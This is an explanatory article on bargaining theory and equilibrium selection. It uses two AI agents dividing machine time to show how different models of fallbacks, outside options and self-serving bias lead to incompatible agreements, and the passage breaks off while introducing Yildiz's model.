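# How the way a negotiation is modelled changes which agreement is selected

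## Bargaining games and what it means to select an agreement

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that deals with parties who can all gain by agreeing but want different agreements. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives as examples a monopolist facing a single buyer, trade between two states, and talks between an employer and a union. In each case, many agreements would leave both sides better off than no agreement, so rationality alone does not determine which one they will reach. An economist predicting the outcome, or a programmer writing negotiation software, has to pick one agreement based on a simplified description of the negotiation: what happens without a deal, which deals are possible, how each side values them, and how the options are presented. Describing the same negotiation differently can lead to a different pick. This becomes a practical problem when each side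 brings its own description, as two AI agents from different developers would.

A small example shows the difficulty. Two AI agents, A and B, built separately, have to divide 100 hours of time on one machine. If they agree on a split, each gets its share. Otherwise each gets a fallback, which in the simplest version is zero hours because the machine stands idle.

### Utility and the bargaining problem

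Bargaining theorists measure what each party gets in utility, a number that expresses how much the party wants an outcome, including outcomes that depend on chance. Suppose agent A finds 40 hours for certain as good as a coin toss between all 100 hours and none. If no hours has utility 0 for A and 100 hours has utility 1, the coin toss has utility 0.5, and so do 40 hours. Nash showed that a few assumptions about consistent choice are enough to give every outcome such a number. The numbers are not unique, because if u represents A's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are therefore arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a utility of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B does not mean that A is happier than B. In the plain version of the example, each agent values every hour equally, so hours can serve as utility.

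Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides on microeconomic theory, defines a bargaining problem as a pair (U, d). The feasible set U contains the pair of utilities that each possible agreement would give the parties. The disagreement point d is the pair of utilities they receive if they reach no agreement. At least one agreement must give both parties more utility than d, or they would have nothing to bargain about. U must also be convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. It will be convex if the parties can agree to settle the matter by lottery. For the machine, U is every pair of shares that totals 100 hours or less, and d is (0, 0).

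### The demand game and its many equilibria

The pair (U, d) leaves out how the parties negotiate. The simplest model that includes this is the demand game, which Nash introduced in 1953. Each agent claims a number of hours without seeing the other's claim. If the claims total 100 or less, each agent gets what it claimed; otherwise, both get the fallback.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose A claims x of the 100 hours and B claims the remaining 100 − x, and each share is more than that agent's fallback. If A claims less, it gets less, and if it claims more, the total exceeds 100 and A gets only its fallback. The same is true of B, so every such division is an equilibrium. With zero fallbacks, there are 99 of these divisions in whole hours, from 1/99 to 99/1, and infinitely many if agents can claim fractions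 of an hour. There is also an equilibrium in which both agents claim all 100 hours and get nothing. Neither can do better alone, because the other has left no hours to claim.

In some equilibria, the agents choose their claims at random. Connell and Rasmusen's *Splitting a Pie* derives a family of these, one of which can be applied to the machine example. Each agent claims exactly 30 hours with probability 3/7 and otherwise draws a claim between 30 and 70, with higher claims more likely. Against an opponent who does this, every claim from 30 to 70 yields 30 hours on average, so neither agent has a reason to change. Together they expect to get 60 of the 100 hours. The other 40 are lost, on average, because the claims add up to more than 100 or leave time unused.

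Equilibrium therefore does not tell A what to expect of B, which is a problem for the usual defence of the concept. Nash argued that a rational prediction should be unique, that the players should be able to use it, and that knowing it should not lead any of them to depart from it. Any prediction that meets all three conditions is an equilibrium. Van Damme (2002) observes in *Strategic Equilibrium* that this argument seems to make sense only if the theory identifies a single equilibrium in each game, and many games have several. A rule or process that picks one is a method of equilibrium selection, and John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to build a method that would cover every game.

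The same difficulty arises in more complex games. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for cooperation between language models, analyses a small board on which two players border the same neutral province. In one equilibrium the first player takes the province and everyone then disbands their armies; in the other the second player takes it. Both equilibria are efficient, meaning that no outcome is better for one player without being worse for another, but each of the two players prefers the one in which it gets the province. If the players fail to settle on either, the outcome is inefficient.

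### The Nash bargaining solution

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes two ways to reach the same answer. One is to model the negotiation as a game, move by move. The other is to list general properties that any reasonable answer should have and show that only one answer has them all.

The second route leads to the Nash bargaining solution, for which Osborne sets out four properties, or axioms. Efficiency means that the parties do not settle on an agreement when another would be better for both. Symmetry means that if the feasible set and the fallbacks look the same from both sides, the parties gain equally. Independence of utility scale is an invariance requirement. Changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility changes only how its preferences are described, so it must not change the agreement. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that if the parties would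 choose some agreement from a large set, they should still choose it from a smaller set that contains it, provided the fallback is unchanged.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It selects the feasible agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

For the machine with zero fallbacks, that means finding the x that maximises x(100 − x). A 90/10 division gives a product of 900, 70/30 gives 2,100, 60/40 gives 2,400 and 50/50 gives the maximum of 2,500.

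Equal division follows from efficiency and symmetry alone here, since this problem looks the same from both sides. The product is needed in asymmetric problems, and Nash's proof explains why it appears. The two utility scales can be chosen so that the fallback is at (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible agreement then has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make the points between it and (1, 1) feasible too, and those close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where utilities add up to 2. For the square, efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1). The feasible set is part of the square and contains (1, 1), so by the fourth axiom (1, 1) is its solution too, and by the third axiom the result holds when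 the parties return to their original scales.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack trade small possessions without money. Under the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife, which raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5. These gains don't show that Bill got the better deal, because doubling all of Jack's utilities would raise his gain to 10 and the product of the two gains from 60 to 120 without changing which trade is best.

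The axioms don't describe how two parties who simply name their claims would arrive at this division, and Nash tried to fill that gap with the demand game. He knew that the game had "an infinite number of inequivalent equilibrium points", a phrase quoted in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020). To address this, he replaced the strict limit on total claims with a gradual one. Here, that means claims totalling slightly more than 100 hours might still go through, with a probability h that falls quickly but smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the total rises. An agent that raises its claim a little now gains a little if the claims go through, but makes that less likely. These effects balance at A's best claim, x, which equals h divided by the rate at which h is falling. B's best claim, y, satisfies the same equation with the same h, so x = y. As the drop in h gets steeper, the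 total approaches 100 and the claims approach 50/50.

Duman and Trockel dispute how much this proves. They apply the same method but raise h to the power 1/(2α) for one player and 1/(2(1 − α)) for the other, where α is any number between 0 and 1. The balance then gives x and y in the ratio α to 1 − α. With α = 0.7 the surviving division is 70/30, and any other division that leaves both agents with something survives for some value of α. A defender of Nash can answer that two parties to one negotiation should face the same odds. That answer is fair if both see the same facts, but much weaker if each party works from its own estimate of which claims will go through, as separately built agents may well do.

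### A situation and a model of it

All of these results take the bargaining problem as given. In his 1950 paper Nash assumed that each party has full knowledge of the other's tastes and preferences, so both are in effect looking at the same diagram. Real negotiators start from a situation: a machine, a calendar, two sets of users, and whatever would actually happen if the talks broke down. Each then builds a model of it, and two competent modellers can build different ones. The places where they can part ways include these:

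| Modelling choice | Two ways to model the machine-time negotiation |
|---|---|
| Fallback | The machine stands idle without a deal, or an administrator assigns the hours |
| Beliefs | A thinks the administrator would favour A; B thinks the opposite |
| Feasible agreements | Any number of hours, or only whole days |
| Utility scale | Hours of machine time, or the money the hours would earn |
| Strategy list | One simultaneous claim each, or offers in turn |
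| Labels | 100 interchangeable hours, or hours with dates, some of them at a weekend |
| Wording | "How many hours do you want?", or "How many will you give up?" |

Even a seemingly minor change to the list of strategies can greatly affect which agreement is selected. Suppose the agents take turns making offers instead of naming claims at the same time, and the talks collapse with some small probability p each time one of them refuses. From the equations Osborne gives for this game, whoever makes the first offer gets 100/(2 − p) hours, which is 52.6 hours with a 10 per cent risk of collapse and 50.3 with a 1 per cent risk. As p shrinks to zero, the division approaches the Nash bargaining solution. An agent that models the talks as alternating offers can therefore expect one specific division, whereas the demand game allows a whole range of divisions.

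The entries in the table differ in kind. If the models differ about the fallback, at least one of them is wrong about the world, and few people would object that the fallback affects the agreement. But the hours and the agents' wishes are the same whether or not a model records the hours with dates. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, as printed in *Econometrica* (1953), leaves out such details on purpose. It treats the courses of action open to the parties as "abstract objects without special qualities" and keeps only the parties' attitudes to the results. But two people who have to coordinate may both notice an option that stands out because of its name or position, which economists call a focal point, and a model without labels cannot represent this.

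### Two claims that fit together

Suppose A and B, working separately, each build a model, apply some rule to it, and arrive at one division of the 100 hours. Each then claims the share that its own division gives it. They have selected the same agreement if the two claims add up to exactly 100.

If the agents' models select different agreements, their claims can total too much or too little. Suppose A's model leads to 60/40 in A's favour and B's model leads to 50/50. A claims 60 hours and B claims 50. The claims total 110, so both agents get the fallback of zero, although either division would have given each of them at least 40 hours. If the models are the other way round, A claims 50 and B claims 40. Both get what they claim, and ten hours go to nobody. Whether hours are wasted in this way depends partly on the rules. Connell and Rasmusen describe versions of the game in which the parties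 share whatever their claims leave over, either equally or in proportion to the claims. In all these versions, the parties still get the fallback when their claims total too much, because otherwise nothing would stop them from claiming more and more.

The test depends only on the agents' claims. Two agents with different models pass if both models lead to 50/50. Agents also pass if they misjudge the fallback in the same way and apply the same rule. An agent with an accurate model can fail if the other agent's model is inaccurate or the other agent uses a different rule.

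The two failures also differ greatly in how much they lose, which gives a cautious agent a reason to claim less than its model recommends. Suppose A expects B to claim 50 hours but allows a 10 per cent chance that B will claim 51. If A claims 50, it gets nothing one time in ten, so it averages 45 hours. If A claims 49, it gets 49 every time. If B reasons the same way and also claims 49, two hours of machine time go unused even though both agents had worked out the same division.

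## How the choice of fallback changes the agreement

Suppose agents A and B still have to divide the original machine's 100 hours, but A could instead take 36 hours on a second machine and give up any share of the original. B has no such alternative, and both agents know this. Bargaining theorists have modelled this kind of alternative in at least three ways, which give A 68, 50 and 60 hours.

### The alternative as disagreement point

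The most direct method is to put 36 into Nash's formula as A's disagreement payoff and zero as B's. The solution is then the x that maximises (x − 36)(100 − x). The product is 700 if A gets 50 hours, 960 if A gets 60, and reaches its maximum of 1,024 when A gets 68. Agreement gives the two agents 64 more hours in total than their fallbacks would. When every hour counts the same to both, the formula divides that surplus equally, so A gets 36 + 32 = 68 hours and B gets 32. Each extra hour in A's fallback adds half an hour to its share.

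The formula does not specify what counts as disagreement. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of models that spell out each move, lists three ways talks can fail: one party may walk out, an outside event may end them, or the parties may go on refusing each other's offers for ever. A's 36 hours can have a different role in each case.

### Offers in turn, under risk or impatience

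Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied how the agreement depends on the fallback, using a game in which the agents take turns making offers with no time limit. The solution excludes threats that a party would not want to carry out when the time came, a requirement that Selten named subgame perfection. Refusing an offer must also have some disadvantage, or neither party would have a reason to settle.

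In one version the cost is the risk, p, that the talks collapse after a refusal. If they do, A now goes to the second machine for its 36 hours and B gets nothing. When A makes a proposal, it offers B just enough that B would gain nothing by refusing, and B treats A in the same way. Let x be the hours A gets under its own proposal and y the hours A gets under B's. Then:

100 − x = (1 − p)(100 − y)

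y − 36 = (1 − p)(x − 36)

The left side of each equation is what the responding agent gains over its fallback by accepting. The right side is its gain from a counter-offer, multiplied by the chance that it gets to make one. With p at 10 per cent, A gets 69.7 hours if it proposes first and 66.3 if B does. At 1 per cent the figures are 68.2 and 67.8. As p shrinks, both approach 68, which is the Nash solution. The equations together imply that (x − 36)(100 − x) equals (y − 36)(100 − y), so the two proposals always have the same Nash product. They lie on either side of the split that maximises this product, and they move closer together as p shrinks, so both must approach that split.

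In the other version, nothing interrupts the talks, but hours that arrive later are worth less. If each round of delay multiplies their value to both agents by 0.95, the equations become 100 − x = 0.95(100 − y) and y = 0.95x. The number 36 no longer appears, because neither agent gets any hours if they never agree, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). A gets 51.3 hours if it proposes first and 48.7 if B does. As the rounds get shorter, the division tends to 50/50 if the agents are equally patient. If the hours instead lose 1 per cent of their value to A and 3 per cent to B for each week of waiting, A's share tends to 3/(1 + 3), or 75 hours.

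The two versions also call for different utilities. Under the risk of breakdown, utility has to reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose agent A finds 25 hours for certain as good as a coin toss between 100 hours and none, so that its utility is the square root of its hours. If breakdown leaves both agents with nothing, Nash's formula gives A only 33 hours. In the impatience version, A's utility instead has to reflect how many hours now it would accept in place of a larger number later, and its caution about risk has no effect. A modeller who uses A's attitude to risk to predict talks driven by delay is therefore using the wrong utility.

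Both pressures can operate at once, and the survey by Binmore and colleagues gives a formula for this case. Let λ be the rate at which outside events break off talks and ρ the rate at which delay erodes value for each agent. A's disagreement payoff is then 36 × λ/(λ + ρ), and if the agents are equally patient, A gets 50 + 18λ/(λ + ρ) hours. If the two rates are equal, A gets 59 hours. As λ grows relative to ρ, A's share rises from 50 towards 68 hours.

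The disagreement point includes the full value of A's alternative if A can use it during the dispute. According to the survey, the disagreement payoffs in a wage dispute should be what each side receives during the strike. Similarly, if the agents are negotiating over a weekly allocation and A can run its work on the second machine at 36 hours a week while the talks continue, the disagreement point is (36, 0) again and A gets 68.

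### An alternative that A must leave to use

Often A can get the 36 hours only by leaving the talks for good. Suppose A can leave whenever it has just refused an offer from B, and both agents are equally impatient. If A stays, it can expect about 50 hours. A may threaten to leave unless B concedes more, but B has no reason to believe the threat because leaving would give A only 36 hours, so the division stays at 50/50.

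The alternative starts to matter when it is worth more than A would get by staying. If A could get 60 hours on the second machine, A would leave rather than accept 50. B would then have to offer 60, but no more, and would keep 40. Nash's formula with 60 as the disagreement payoff would instead give A 80. Economists call this the outside-option principle. An alternative that a party can take only by leaving sets a minimum for its share, and has no effect if it is worth less than the party would get by staying.

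The result depends on when a party may leave. In the model just described, A can leave only after hearing an offer from B, so B always has a last chance to keep A. Avner Shaked examined the case in which a party can leave right after the other side refuses its offer, which the survey by Binmore and colleagues compares to deals made quickly by telephone. A can then present an offer as final. Shaked found several equilibria, some in which B believes the threat and others in which B does not, so changing who speaks last brings back the problem of selecting an equilibrium.

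Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the outside option principle in the laboratory against what they considered the naive practice of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs. The strategic prediction performed well in comparison. This is evidence that it is the more accurate of the two predictions, but it does not establish that people bargain as the model requires.

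*A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) reports a broader experiment that varied five features of alternating-offer bargaining, including the second mover's outside option, the cost of delay and the chance of breakdown. Each feature took two values, giving 32 versions of the game and 16 different predictions. The data largely refuted the predictions, and many outcomes were inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and their opponents seemed to expect it. Even so, behaviour changed in the predicted direction from one version to another.

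### Harsanyi and Selten's answer

In Harsanyi and Selten's model, both agents name a complete division at the same time. If they name the same division, it takes effect; otherwise neither gets anything. A can instead leave and collect its 36 hours for certain, but if it stays and fails to match B, it loses those hours too. Van Damme reports that, in their solution, a player with an outside option gets a share of the total equal to one half or the square root of the option's share, whichever is larger. A's option is 0.36 of the total, and the square root of 0.36 is 0.6, so A gets 60 hours.

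The square root comes from how their theory assigns initial expectations to the players. If the candidate divisions are 60/40 and 50/50, B does not know how likely A thinks each one is, and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.

A would get 36 hours by leaving, which equals a 60 per cent chance of 60 hours. It would therefore name 60/40 only if it thought B at least 60 per cent likely to name it too, which is the case for 40 per cent of the probabilities A might assign. A would name 50/50 only if it thought B at least 72 per cent likely to do the same, which is the case for 28 per cent of them. For the remaining 32 per cent, A would rather leave. B therefore expects 0.40 × 40 = 16 hours from naming 60/40 and 0.28 × 50 = 14 from naming 50/50, so it plans to name 60/40.

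A first plans to leave, since by the same kind of reasoning it expects fewer than 28 hours from naming either division. But the procedure then has each agent give growing weight to what the other actually plans. Once A is confident enough that B will name 60/40, it does better by naming it too. If a division gives A x hours, B plans to name the one that maximizes (100 − x)(1 − 36/x), which is x = 60. In effect, B accepts ten hours fewer than it would get from an equal split because a more generous division makes A less likely to leave.

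The same theory gives 68 hours instead of 60 if one detail changes, so that A still gets its 36 hours after staying and failing to agree. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, point out that Harsanyi and Selten's solution to a demand game coincides with Nash's split, here 68 hours, provided each party receives its disagreement payoff whenever the claims are incompatible.

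The survey by Binmore and colleagues calls it "worrying" that Harsanyi and Selten's conclusions about outside options differ so much from the outside-option principle, while conceding that the two bargaining models are not strictly comparable. The gap changes with the size of the option:

| Hours A can get elsewhere | Used as disagreement point | Outside-option principle | Harsanyi and Selten's formula |
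|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 58 | 50 | 50 |
| 36 | 68 | 50 | 60 |
| 64 | 82 | 64 | 80 |

Harsanyi and Selten's formula agrees with the outside-option principle when A's option is small and comes close to Nash's when it is large. Nash's formula gives A the average of A's option and 100. Harsanyi and Selten's figure, once it exceeds 50, is the geometric mean of the same two numbers, which is always a little lower than the average.

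A better fallback never hurts A in any of these models, because no division can go ahead without A's consent. It can hurt a party in a larger group that decides by majority. According to a University of Nottingham research summary, a party with a good fallback must be offered more to win its support, so the others may form a majority without it. A party's payoff rises with the value of its fallback under unanimity but falls under every weaker voting rule, at least when the fallback is good enough.

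### When A and B use different models

If A treats its 36 hours as a disagreement payoff and B treats them as an outside option, A claims 68 hours and B claims 50. The claims total 118 hours, more than the 100 available, so the talks fail. A uses the second machine for 36 hours, B gets nothing, and the original machine stands idle. Both would have done better if they had used the same model, whichever it was, because A would have received at least 50 hours and B at least 32. If instead A applies the outside-option principle and B uses Nash's formula, A claims 50 hours and B claims 32, which leaves 18 hours unused.

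If only one agent uses Harsanyi and Selten's formula, the two claims still do not add up to 100. If A uses it and claims 60 while B claims 50, the total is 110. If B uses it and claims 40 while A claims 68, the total is 108. With three models available to each agent, there are nine pairings, and the claims add up to 100 only in the three where both agents use the same model.

The agents in this example agree on the facts about the second machine, and neither has miscalculated. But they have no shared view on whether A can use that machine while the talks continue, whether the offer of 36 hours survives a failed negotiation, or whether the talks are more likely to end by accident or to drag on. Telling each other that "A can get 36 hours elsewhere" would not settle any of these questions.

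### How strongly people respond to a fallback

When two bargainers differ only in their disagreement payoffs, Nash's formula and the other well-known bargaining solutions all predict that an extra pound in a bargainer's own fallback raises their share by 50 pence, and that an extra pound in the opponent's fallback lowers it by 50 pence.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) tested this in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, using both a demand game and free bargaining, in which either side could propose and accept divisions until time ran out. Subjects faced changing opponents and knew both fallbacks, which were drawn at random between 5 and 45 per cent of the sum at stake. In the demand game, an extra pound of fallback raised a subject's own share by only about 20 pence, and an extra pound for the opponent lowered it by slightly less. In free bargaining,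 both effects were about 30 pence. At these rates, a fallback of 36 hours on the machine would raise A's share from 50 hours to about 57 in a demand game and about 61 in free bargaining.

Risk aversion does not explain the shortfall, because under the standard forms that Anbarci and Feltovich considered, the two effects should still add up to at least a pound. A simple model in which people also care about what the other person receives did account for the main results.

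In their 2017 experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich looked at why the response is so weak. They had 176 subjects at the University of Aberdeen bargain in pairs over £10. The subjects earned their fallbacks instead of being assigned them. For five minutes before bargaining, each subject used a key to turn strings of letters into numbers, and every correct string added 15 pence to that subject's fallback. One member of each pair had shorter strings to encode, so the fallbacks were usually unequal. About a quarter of the time, one of the two had earned more than £5, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no agreement.

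In the demand game, subjects whose fallbacks were both below £5 responded to them far less than theory predicts. Free bargaining and a fallback above £5 each strengthened the response, but neither was enough alone to match the prediction. Subjects used roughly their whole advantage only in free bargaining with one fallback above £5. Plausibly, people who cannot see what the other will claim choose an equal split because it seems safe, and give it up when it would leave one of them with less than their fallback and they have time to find another division. Every subject earned their fallback, so the experiment cannot show whether earning it made a difference.

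Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer found in 1982 that many pairs divided the money equally even though this left one person with much less than their fallback. Anbarci and Feltovich give this finding little weight when considering anonymous bargaining, because Hoffman and Spitzer's subjects sat face to face and had to sign a joint record of the agreement.

These results add another candidate for the two agents. An agent fitted to human bargaining data and playing a demand game would claim about 57 hours in A's position. If the agent in B's position used Nash's formula, it would claim 32, leaving 11 hours unclaimed.

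### Fallbacks that depend on what is at stake

A pair of numbers describes the fallback well when disagreement means that the parties part, as when a buyer leaves one stall in a bazaar for the next, but less well when they will go on fighting over the same thing. *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2008) replaces the disagreement point with a disagreement function, which gives the outcome of a conflict for every set of agreements that the parties might still be disputing.

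In Esteban and Sákovics's example, two siblings must divide an inheritance of ten euros. If they go to court, they will spend seven euros on the dispute, leaving two euros for the sibling with the more influential lawyer and one for the other. Nash's formula gives each sibling half of the seven euros they save by agreeing, so they get 5.50 and 4.50. Esteban and Sákovics argue instead that because no agreement can give the siblings less than two euros and one euro, they may as well settle those three euros now and limit the dispute to the other seven.

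If conflict always wastes 70 per cent of whatever is at stake and splits the rest two to one, the siblings could expect 1.40 and 0.70 from fighting over the seven euros. They can settle those amounts as well, which leaves 4.90 in dispute. If they repeat this step indefinitely, the stronger sibling's total (2 + 1.40 + 0.98 and so on) approaches 6.67 and the weaker one's approaches 3.33.

The argument rests on a single axiom, that the agreement should not change when the parties rule out every division that at least one of them would reject in favour of conflict. With a fixed disagreement point, the axiom removes unacceptable divisions only once. With a disagreement function, the dispute over the remaining divisions has a new fallback, which rules out more divisions, and this repeats until only one remains. When conflict wastes a constant proportion of the stakes, the parties divide everything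 in the ratio of their fallbacks, however large the waste. Under Nash's formula, greater waste moves the division closer to equal.

Esteban and Sákovics insist that the modeller may not choose the disagreement function freely, since it describes a real conflict. They derive one from a contest in which each party spends effort to win the whole prize. Suppose that A and B would lobby an administrator for all 100 hours, that A's effort counts twice as much as B's, and that the cost of effort rises with its cube. In equilibrium both make the same effort, and A wins two times in three. After the cost of lobbying, A expects the equivalent of 59.3 hours and B 25.9, and lobbying uses up the remaining 14.8. Nash's formula then gives A 66.7 hours, and the disagreement function gives it 69.6. The difference is small because this contest wastes little.

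The effect can also be very large. Suppose that if the agents cannot agree, an administrator will give A 36 per cent of the hours still in dispute and B nothing, with the rest lost to delay. If they bargain over all 100 hours at once, the fallback is (36, 0), as before, and Nash's formula gives A 68. But if they first agree to give A those 36 hours, A can expect 36 per cent of the remaining 64, or about 23 more. If they then agree to give A those hours too, and keep repeating this step, A's total approaches 100.

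This result depends on partial agreements surviving a later breakdown. Esteban and Sákovics think this is realistic, and point out that countries at war accept limits on what they bomb and that litigants settle parts of a case before trial. But the administrator would give B nothing at any stage, so B loses nothing by refusing to settle in pieces. If a failed negotiation reopened the whole 100 hours, A's fallback would stay at 36 hours, and the repeated steps that raise A's share from 68 hours to 100 could not start.

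## Litigants who read one case file differently

So far, agents A and B have agreed on what each would get without a deal, but often the parties can only estimate this. If a lawsuit does not settle, they get whatever the judge decides, minus their legal costs, and each has to predict that decision from the evidence.

Suppose there is no second machine, and an administrator will hold a hearing to divide the 100 hours if A and B do not agree on a division. Each agent would lose the equivalent of 10 hours by going to the hearing. If both expect an equal ruling, each expects a net 40 hours, and both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40 to a hearing. If each expects the administrator to award it 70 hours, each expects a net 60. No division gives 60 to both, so they go to the hearing and end up with the equivalent of 80 hours between them.

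More generally, suppose A expects the ruling to give it a hours, B expects it to give B b hours, and the hearing costs each of them c. Some division satisfies both only if

a + b − 100 ≤ 2c

The left side is the number of hours that both agents expect to win, and the right side is their combined cost of the hearing. With c at 10, if each expects 55 hours, both would accept any division from 45/55 to 55/45. If each expects 60, both would accept only 50/50. Above 60, no division is acceptable to both, so Nash's formula has no solution.

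### One file and two predictions

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer measured how far two parties' predictions diverge when both have the same evidence. Each pair of subjects read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One subject played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each knew that the other had the same material and that a judge had read it and set an award, but the researchers kept the amount, $30,560, secret.

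Before negotiating, each subject privately wrote down a guess at the judge's award and the settlement they considered fair. The lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) give the other rules of the 1995 version. A subject earned $1 for a guess within $5,000 of the award. The defendant started with $10 and lost $1 for every $10,000 that went to the plaintiff. The pair had 30 minutes, and every five minutes both submitted a bid. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. Otherwise each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. A pair that never settled paid $50,000 in fees between them, and the judge's award took effect.

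In the first version of the experiment, from 1993, plaintiffs guessed an award $14,527 higher on average than defendants did, and the settlement they considered fair was $17,709 higher, according to McAdams's (1998) review of experiments on law and economics. George Priest and Benjamin Klein had explained trials as the result of random errors that lead the plaintiff to estimate the award too high or the defendant too low. Random errors would leave both sides with the same average guess, but in the experiment the errors depended on the participant's role, a pattern the researchers call self-serving bias.

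*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later run of the experiment, in which the average gap between the two sides' guesses was $6,562 among the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 among the 10 that did not. By the inequality above, guesses $41,800 apart leave some room for a settlement at the first bid, when a pair still has $50,000 in fees to save, but none after one failed bid, when only $40,000 remains. By its own predictions, then, the average failed pair could have settled at the start.

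Some of these subjects may have held out for better terms, and ideas of fairness probably mattered too. In the 1993 data, the gap between the two sides' views of a fair settlement predicted failure to settle slightly better than the gap between their guesses at the award. McAdams reports that the size of legal costs had no significant effect on how often pairs settled. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found the same kind of bias in simulated talks where failure to settle led to a strike, and strikes were longer when the bias was larger.

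### Learning the role after reading

These comparisons do not show that the bias causes the failures, since a combative person might both guess in their own favour and bargain hard. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested for causation by varying when subjects learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file and making their guesses, and others learned it afterwards, just before negotiating.

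According to McAdams, 72 per cent of pairs settled when they knew their roles while reading the case file, and 94 per cent when they did not. The two sides' guesses and ideas of fairness differed only in the first group. Autor adds that when participants learned their roles no longer seemed to matter once the analysis controlled for these differences, which suggests that the timing affected settlement through the guesses. The researchers' explanation, given in his slides, is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers, and their results largely matched the original.

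The researchers suggested that more information about a dispute may make settlement less likely, because it gives each side more to interpret in its own favour. But in an earlier experiment by Linda Stanley and Don Coursey, where the colour of a chip drawn from an urn decided the trial, pairs who could sample more chips beforehand settled more often. The two are compatible, since a sample of chips leaves much less room for interpretation than 27 pages of testimony.

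These experiments tested only people, who became biased when they were told which side they represented before they read the file. The results cannot show whether an AI agent would become biased too if a developer gave it the information in the same order.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Real litigants know which side they are on from the day of the accident, so courts cannot use this remedy. In their 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues tested a remedy that courts could use. They gave the same file to 98 business students, whose results counted towards a course grade. In about half of the pairs, both students also read a note saying that disputants often overlook weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the ruling. The note asked them to list the weaknesses of their own case, and the other side never saw the list.

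| | Usual instructions (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average rounds to settlement | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The students who listed weaknesses still made different guesses, but the defendant's guess was about as likely as the plaintiff's to be the higher one. When the defendant's guess is higher, both litigants are pessimistic, and they have more room to settle than if their guesses matched. The size of the gap between the guesses also no longer predicted how long a pair took to settle.

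A warning alone probably would not have worked. In earlier research, telling subjects about the bias changed neither the bias nor the settlement rate, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The students may have guessed what the experimenters wanted, though. The experiment also left out much of real litigation, such as lawyers acting for clients and insurers who care about precedents.

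Evidence from outside the laboratory is similar but harder to interpret. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which asked each side which other districts it considered comparable to its own and also found self-serving judgements of fairness. Autor notes that the answers may have been strategic and that some third factor may have caused both the answers and the strikes. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites several studies for the claim that mutually optimistic litigants often fail to settle. Professional training does not seem to remove the problem. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students in the roles of opposing counsel, report that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness among practising lawyers as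 well as students.

### The common prior

Game theorists usually exclude this kind of disagreement by assumption. In the late 1960s John Harsanyi devised the standard way to model private information, in which each party has several possible "types", each representing what it might know or want. Most models add a common prior, under which the parties start from the same probabilities for every combination of types, and their beliefs differ only because they have observed different things. Two litigants who have read the same file and know nothing else must then make the same prediction.

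Defenders of the common-prior assumption argue that it is hard to say why two rational people who have had exactly the same information should disagree. Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people share a prior, and each one's probability for some event is common knowledge between them (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on), the two probabilities must be equal. Two litigants who share a prior therefore could not both go to court openly confident of winning, because each would have reason to reconsider on seeing the other's confidence. The assumption also constrains modellers, who could explain almost any outcome if each party were allowed to believe anything.

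The main argument against assuming a common prior is that probability theory governs how people should revise their beliefs but does not fix where they should start. Two people can each reason correctly from different starting points and still disagree after seeing the same evidence. The litigants are a weaker example of this than they may seem, because the researchers assigned the roles at random. Plaintiffs and defendants therefore had the same starting beliefs on average, and their roles changed how they read the file. This looks more like faulty reasoning than a difference in priors, but a model that assumes a common prior would still mispredict their behaviour.

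### When optimism delays agreement

Optimistic parties can still agree quickly, as the economist Muhamet Yildiz showed in *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003). In his model, chance decides which party makes the offer in each round, and the parties disagree about the odds. Suppose A and B each expect to make the offer 80 per cent of the time, each knows what the other expects, and each round of delay reduces the value of the hours by a tenth.

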